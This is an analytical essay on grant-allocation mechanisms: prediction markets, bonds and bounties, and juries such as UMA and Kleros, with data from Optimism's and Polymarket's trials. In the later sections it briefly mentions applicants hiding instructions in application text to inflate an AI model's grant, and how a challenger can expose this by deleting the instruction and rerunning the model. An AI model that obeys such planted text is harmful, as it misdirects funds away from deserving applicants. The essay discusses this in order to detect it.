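Lesaege gave his three lowest ratings to the market's three favourites. The market's average error was 32 points, compared with 38 for the scores on Criticker, the film site where he records his ratings. ChatGPT's average error was 19 on Lesaege's account, which had information about his tastes and past ratings, and about 42 without that history. Kleros doesn't say whether it asked ChatGPT before Lesaege had seen the films.

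Kleros is too generous in calling the market's lead over Criticker "a real signal, not noise", since guessing 50 for every film would have given an average error of 22. By Kleros's own measure, the market's ranking of the five films was also as wrong as possible. Still, five films are too few to show that the traders knew nothing, especially as Kleros selected only one of them at random.

Lesaege named two biases that could explain the high prices. He is more likely to remember and rate films he liked, and more likely to watch films he expects to enjoy. His percentile scores therefore compare each new film with mostly good ones, so a film somebody else chose for him will tend to score low. These biases should affect all the films others chose, whether or not they were favourites.

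Picking the films with the highest prices adds a separate error, much as picking the top contest entry does, because those films tend to be the ones traders overrated most. *Judge Dredd* gives a rough way to separate this error from the rest of the overpricing, because its price played no part in its selection. It was overpriced by 17 points, while the three favourites were overpriced by 43 on average.

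If *Judge Dredd*'s price was typical, the favourites were priced about 15 points above the average film. If the prices had contained no information, picking the highest would account for those 15 points. The general biases could account for another 17, leaving 11 for bad luck or for traders wrongly assuming that he likes famous films. The 17 is very uncertain because it is based on only one random film.

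The selection rule also discouraged traders from correcting the favourites' prices. A trader who was sure that Lesaege would dislike *Alien* could profit by betting against it only if he watched it. If she pushed its price out of the top three, he probably wouldn't watch it, and her bet would earn nothing. Othman and Sandholm identified this problem.

In the second round, Lesaege chose the list of candidate films himself. That should reduce the biases he named, but not the error from picking the films with the highest prices. To measure that error, Kleros would need to have him watch more films chosen at random.

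### Optimism's grants trial

In 2025 Optimism tested a market that forecast results instead of opinions. It offered five grants of 100,000 OP, its own token, to projects that could attract deposits to the Superchain, a group of networks that includes Optimism's own. Forecasters bet play money on how much the dollar value of each project's deposits would grow between 20 March and 12 June if it got a grant. The five projects with the highest forecasts won the grants. Optimism's Grants Council, which normally awards grants, ranked the same projects separately.

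Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* (2025) reports that 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades on 22 projects, after Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots. Forecast growth for the five winners totaled about $239 million, but a forum reply put the actual growth at about $31 million. Traders ranked Rocket Pool first, with forecast growth of $59 million, but its deposits stayed at zero.

The market ranked the projects better than the council did. Its five choices gained about $32.5 million more than the council's top five. Two projects were on both lists, so the difference came from the other three on each list, and mainly from one of the market's choices, Balancer & Beets. The council had ranked it sixth, one point short of the top five. The market also chose the worst performer on either list.

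In *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, a critic speaking for the council objected that Balancer & Beets had lost deposits when measured in ether, Ethereum's currency, so its gain in dollars came from rising prices. The critic also said the council had no information about how projects planned to use their grants. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual application process. Five projects drawn at random would have been a better comparison, as another forum member suggested.

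Play money probably explains part of the overestimate. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) describes prizes totaling 10,000 OP for the top 30 forecasters, based mostly on percentage profit. A newcomer with 50 play tokens could therefore bet them all on a long shot without risking real money. Optimism adds that the markets' starting figure of 50 million may have influenced forecasters, and that some may have been trying to steer the grants.

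The trial's markets forecast only how much a project would grow with a grant, so better forecasts wouldn't have shown how much of that growth the grant would cause. One project might grow by $47 million with a grant and $46 million without it, while another might grow by $10 million with a grant and $2 million without it. Under the trial's rule, the fund would choose the first project, though a grant would add eight times as much to the second. To estimate what each grant would add, the fund would need two markets for each project, one forecasting growth with the grant and one without.

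Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* later checked whether the grants had made a difference. The fifth and sixth projects had almost identical forecasts, $41.24 million and $41.20 million, but only the fifth got a grant, so comparing projects near the cut-off was close to a randomized comparison. The grants seemed to increase deposits, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysts accounted for how fast each project had already been growing. Traders may simply have picked projects that were growing anyway, although with five funded projects and 17 others, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

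Uniswap Foundation's *Conditional Funding Markets launch for Unichain lending protocols* describes a later test with real money, in which four lending services competed for a $100,000 grant in July 2025. Morpho received the grant (Uniswap Foundation, 2025). Real money makes exaggeration costly, but a single grant still can't show what the other three services would have done with it.

### When applicants learn what the model rewards

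Applicants will also respond to whichever model a fund chooses. Suppose there are 100 applicants, 20 of whom deserve money, and the model that wins the contest funds anyone with a detailed maintenance plan. At first, 18 deserving applicants and eight others have one, so the model funds 26 projects, 69 percent of them deserving.

Once the fund announces its choice, half of the applicants without a plan have an AI write one. The model now funds 19 deserving projects and 44 others, so only 30 percent of the projects it funds are deserving. The same model would still score 69 percent on last year's applications.

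A rival model might look at how many other programs use a project, which is harder to fake. If 60 percent of its choices were deserving both before and after the announcement, it would lose the contest but do the job better. The contest can't show this, because nobody wrote their application to suit the rival. The rival's 60 percent might also fall if the fund adopted that model and applicants began adding pointless links between their programs.

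Applicants can also try to influence the results that a market forecasts. Optimism warned that its trial might encourage this. The trial measured deposits as a seven-day average ending on a date everyone knew, so a project could have raised its result by attracting money just for that week. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes other ways for a proposer to win a market's approval without creating matching value, and concludes that such a system still needs human reviewers.

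The jury can catch much of this if it checks current applications. In the example, if it checked 30 funded projects at random, it would find about nine deserving ones instead of the expected 21. That drop is large enough to notice, unless the AI-written plans impress the jurors too.

A fund could also draw its model at random from several good ones after applications close. Applicants who don't know whether the model will score plans or users more heavily have less reason to fake either. Keeping the criteria secret would have a similar effect for a while, but rejected applicants would learn something about them from every round, and a public body usually has to give reasons for rejecting an application.

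## Can bounties and paid challenges find what spot checks miss?

Random spot checks will probably miss a fault that affects only five decisions in 5,000. But the people who lose money from those decisions may notice straight away. A fund could use what they know by letting anyone pay to have a decision judged, or by rewarding whoever shows that the model is wrong.

Buterin's 2025 proposal relies on such challenges, and the market design by Yeung and colleagues allows them. Both would pay jurors from forfeited bonds or outside funds, but neither sets a price for a challenge.

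### The price of an objection

UMA, a service that settles disputed bets for the prediction market Polymarket, shows how a challenge can work. Someone proposes a result and posts a bond, usually $750, and anyone who objects must post the same amount, as Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the result stands if nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days. If someone does, the dispute can go to a vote of people who hold UMA's cryptocurrency, which takes another two to four days. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025) proposes a jury instead, and would split the loser's bond between the jurors and the winner.

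Now imagine a grant fund that asks for a $750 bond. A claimant who thinks the model has underpaid her spends $100 worth of time on her case. If the jury agrees with her, she gets her bond back and the missing money. If it doesn't, she loses the bond. When the missing money is *G*, a challenge is worth making only if her chance of winning is above

850 / (*G* + 750).

| Underpayment | Chance of winning she needs |
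|---|---|
| $10,000 | 8% |
| $1,000 | 49% |
| $500 | 68% |
| $100 | 100% |

Whether a project can afford to bring a case depends more on its size than on the strength of the case. Most of Deep Funding's dependencies would be near the bottom of this table. If a core project passes on $7,000 to 70 dependencies, they get $100 each on average. A maintainer who wrongly received nothing would then break even only if she were certain to win, and she would also need $750 to spare.

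A similar bond would have been too high for Garrick Wilhelm, a Polymarket trader who bet $567 that there would be no deal between Israel and Hezbollah. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reports that he lost after 87 percent of the token vote counted Israel's truce with the Lebanese government as such a deal, and that his complaints were unsuccessful.

A lower bond helps only if complaining is also quick. With a $20 bond and a form that takes $5 worth of time, complaining is worthwhile for the maintainer who is owed $100 if the chance of winning is at least 21 percent. But the fund might then receive hundreds of complaints and have too few jurors to judge them, since only about 20 people finished Deep Funding's last set of jury questions.

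Overpayments are a different problem, because no single claimant loses much. If one of 98 projects gets $9,700 too much, each of the others is short by about $100. A fund that wants somebody to object has to offer a reward, perhaps a share of the money it recovers.

### Who watches when nothing goes wrong?

People who check a model's answers for a bounty earn nothing unless they find a false one. Suppose each check costs $20, and a false answer earns the checker $1,000 from the builder's deposit. Checking is then profitable only if more than one answer in 50 is false. If fewer are false, checkers lose money and stop, which makes it safe for builders to cheat again.

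Engineers call this the verifier's dilemma and ran into it with optimistic rollups, which process transactions outside Ethereum and post results that stand unless someone challenges them. *Incentive Schemes for (Optimistic) Rollup Validators* argues that such a system can't settle into a state where one side always cheats or never does, so some risk of failure remains. Designers can make that risk as small as they like by making checks cheaper and deposits larger.

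In the example, the two sides reach a balance when 2 percent of answers are false. If an uncaught false answer is worth $1,000 to the builder, the same as the deposit, watchers check half of all answers, so 1 percent of answers are false and uncaught. That share falls to about 0.2 percent with a $10,000 deposit, or to 0.1 percent with the original deposit and checks that cost $2.

AI can make some checks far cheaper still, such as whether one program really uses another. But it can't do the same for a dispute about how much a compiler deserves, because the jury is the expensive part.

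Small systems may be able to rely on goodwill for auditing. *Optimistic Rollup is not secure enough than you think* accepts this for small rollups but argues that larger ones have to pay for it. Sheng, Rana and colleagues propose paying watchers who prove they did their checks, even if the checks found nothing.

A grant fund could achieve much the same by planting false answers, rewarding whoever finds them, and correcting them before it pays any grants. To make $20 checks worthwhile with a $1,000 reward, it would have to plant one false answer in every 50. That costs an average of $20 per answer, or about $2,000 for 98 core projects and $100,000 for 5,000 dependencies. The fund pays for every check, but it knows that someone is checking the answers.

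### A better model or a fault in the current one

A bounty can also reward a better model. *Trustless Machine Learning Contracts* (Kurtulmus and Daniel, 2018) describes one that runs as a program on Ethereum. The organiser deposits the reward and publishes a digital fingerprint of each batch of her data so that she can't alter it later. The program picks most of the batches at random for training, and she releases those. Builders then submit their models. Once submissions close, she releases the remaining batches, and the program pays the builder whose model scores best on them, if it meets a standard she set in advance.

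The fingerprints stop the organiser from testing the models on fake data and keeping them without paying. If she never releases the test data, builders can have their models scored on the training data instead. This rewards overfitting, but she can't avoid paying by disappearing. She would still have an advantage if she entered her own contest under another name, because she has seen all the answers.

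This kind of bounty is a scored contest with automatic payment, and it can miss rare faults just as a spot check can. A model that is right in 99 percent of hidden cases may well win even if all its errors fall on cryptography libraries. Someone looking for faults needs to find only one of those libraries. But finding a fault doesn't produce a better model, so a fund that pays only for faults may learn that its model is biased and have nothing to replace it with.

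### Can a challenger prove that a judgment is wrong?

In 2021 Twitter tried a bounty for bias, which is harder to define than a security hole. The contest covered a picture-cropping program that predicted whom viewers would want to see first. Twitter had dropped the program after users found that it favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter (2021) opened the contest on 30 July to anyone with an account on HackerOne, a bug-bounty site, and closed it on 6 August. Tech Brew (2021) reports that entrants got the program's code and that the prizes totalled $7,000. The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) reports that entrants found further biases, including against elderly people, disabled people and Arabic script.

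One entry, the *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, used photographs labelled by household income and found that the program favoured cheap rooms but expensive objects. Anyone with the code can repeat that measurement, but whether the pattern harms poor people is debatable. The entrant could say only that it might, for example by reinforcing stereotypes. A week-long contest over a retired program is weak evidence for what a permanent bounty would find, but outsiders did find more than was in the original complaint.

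A challenger can prove some faults in grant decisions by experiment. If an applicant has hidden an instruction in her text, the challenger can delete it, run the model again and show that the grant shrinks. The challenger can also swap the order of two projects and see whether the model's decision changes. A fund could pay for such findings without asking a jury, as long as builders submit working models rather than tables of weights, which can't be rerun.

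These tests won't catch a model that consistently gives one project too much, because only a jury can decide how much is too much. In the trial run, jurors seem to have disagreed with the majority about a quarter of the time. At that rate, if a single juror decided each challenge, even a model that always matched the majority would lose a quarter of them. With a $1,000 reward and a $300 bond, someone who challenged its answers at random would make an average of $25 per challenge, before counting their time. The bond would have to be more than a third of the reward to make random challenges unprofitable, but a high bond also keeps out people who can't afford it.

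### The disputes at Polymarket

In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes among the 159,447 results proposed on Polymarket up to November 2025, or about 1 percent. This low rate is better evidence of accuracy than it would be for a grant fund, because a false result costs the traders on one side as much as it pays those on the other. Someone therefore always has a strong reason to object, though the money at stake is sometimes too little to justify the bond.

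Many disputes are easy to settle, and challenges work well for the mistakes behind them. Liu and colleagues found that 54 percent of the 3,323 UMA votes they studied ended with the ruling "too early", meaning that someone had proposed a result before the question could be answered.

They have worked much less well when the wording is vague or the voters have money at stake. In March 2025, a market with about $7 million in trades asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. It settled as "yes" although there was no such agreement. *Accord* (2026) attributes this to one participant with about a quarter of UMA's voting power. In a later market with over $200 million in trades, voters decided that the jacket and trousers Volodymyr Zelenskyy wore to a NATO summit weren't a suit. In June 2026, a $345 million market stalled over whether an interim agreement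 between the United States and Iran met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" end to hostilities, as Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*.

AI could take over some of this work. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) had language models search the web and rule on 259 past disputes. The best model agreed with UMA 90 percent of the time. This doesn't establish accuracy, since UMA may have been wrong and the models may have read what traders were saying online. The models were bad at predicting from a market's rules whether it would be disputed. The best was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A fund therefore can't rely on a model to predict which decisions people will contest.

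### Who can buy the final ruling?

At UMA, each token carries one vote. In May 2026, all the tokens together were worth about $46 million (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*). *SoK* (2025) found that the 13 largest accounts controlled over 65 percent of the votes, enough to decide any dispute if they voted together.

Many voters also bet. In a random sample of 50 disputed markets, Devor found 36 in which voters had money on the result, and all of those voters voted the way they had bet. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied that these votes hadn't changed any outcome. A Wall Street Journal analysis found voters with a direct stake in only about a fifth of disputes (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*), so the true rate is unclear. One voter who also bet described the choice as "traders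 with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". Voting with a bet doesn't prove dishonesty, because someone who believes the answer is "yes" will bet and vote that way.

UMA takes tokens from voters on the losing side and gives them to the winning side. This punishes careless voting, but if an attacker wins, honest voters lose tokens to the attacker. It also gives voters a reason to side with the largest token holders. In a Polymarket market on whether Donald Trump had talked to Xi Jinping in March 2026, a voter with about a tenth of the votes announced a "yes", and the odds of "yes" rose to 96.5 percent. Polymarket, which leaves its disputes to UMA's voters, then published a clarification that pointed to "no". Dozens of voters switched, and "no" won. A platform can therefore sway a ruling even when outsiders decide it.

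Liu and colleagues found 24 markets, out of about 3,000, where an attacker could have gained more than the stake needed to control the vote. They propose that a trusted reviewer confiscate the stakes of people who vote for a false result, though the result would stand. They admit that this doesn't work for ambiguous questions, because nobody can punish a false vote when there is no agreed true answer. Most disputes about what a project deserves are ambiguous in this way.

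Kleros, the service that Lesaege co-founded, uses juries. People stake tokens to be eligible to serve, and the program draws jurors at random, with larger stakes giving better odds. The jurors vote in secret, and those in the majority get a fee plus the stakes of those who disagreed. Each appeal goes to a jury twice as large plus one, so a case might go from three jurors to seven and then 15. If someone controls a quarter of the stake and all other jurors vote honestly, her chance of holding a majority is about 16 percent on the first jury, 7 percent on the second and 2 percent on the third. Appeals would raise her chance if she controlled more than half of the stake.

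*Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) reports that Kleros had settled more than 1,500 disputes, including some about Gitcoin grants. This shows that people will use paid juries, but it doesn't show that the juries decide correctly. In 2020, *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* noted that nobody had measured Kleros's error rate. Paying jurors to agree with each other is also risky for grants, because a juror who privately prefers an obscure library may vote for the famous one if she expects the others to.

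Deep Funding doesn't weight its jurors by wealth, but one person can own several Ethereum Name Service (ENS) names and join the jury under each. A committee of three filters the jurors' judgments, so a project that wanted to buy a ruling would probably do better to bribe the committee.

### Where a bounty is worth paying

A bounty can work alone for faults that a challenger can demonstrate, such as a hidden instruction, a duplicate payment or a grant to a repository that no longer exists. For biased weights, a bounty needs to be paired with a contest that supplies a better model once someone has shown that the current one is wrong. A market can also help, because it lets people who spot a wrong weight profit from it without waiting for a jury to hear their case.

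Catching small errors that affect many people requires a bounty for showing a pattern. If a model underpays 70 dependencies by $100 each, no single maintainer has a reason to object, though together they lose $7,000. The fund could offer a fifth of that, $1,400, to anyone who shows that the model undervalues the whole group, and have its jury judge a random sample of the 70. A challenger who posts a $750 bond and does $300 worth of work would need only a 49 percent chance of winning to break even.

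Bounties add little when jurors are evenly split, because the ruling then depends mostly on who sits on the jury. They also don't help against a bias that the jury shares with the model. For example, a jury that favours famous projects will reject a complaint that the model favours them, and the challenger will lose her bond.
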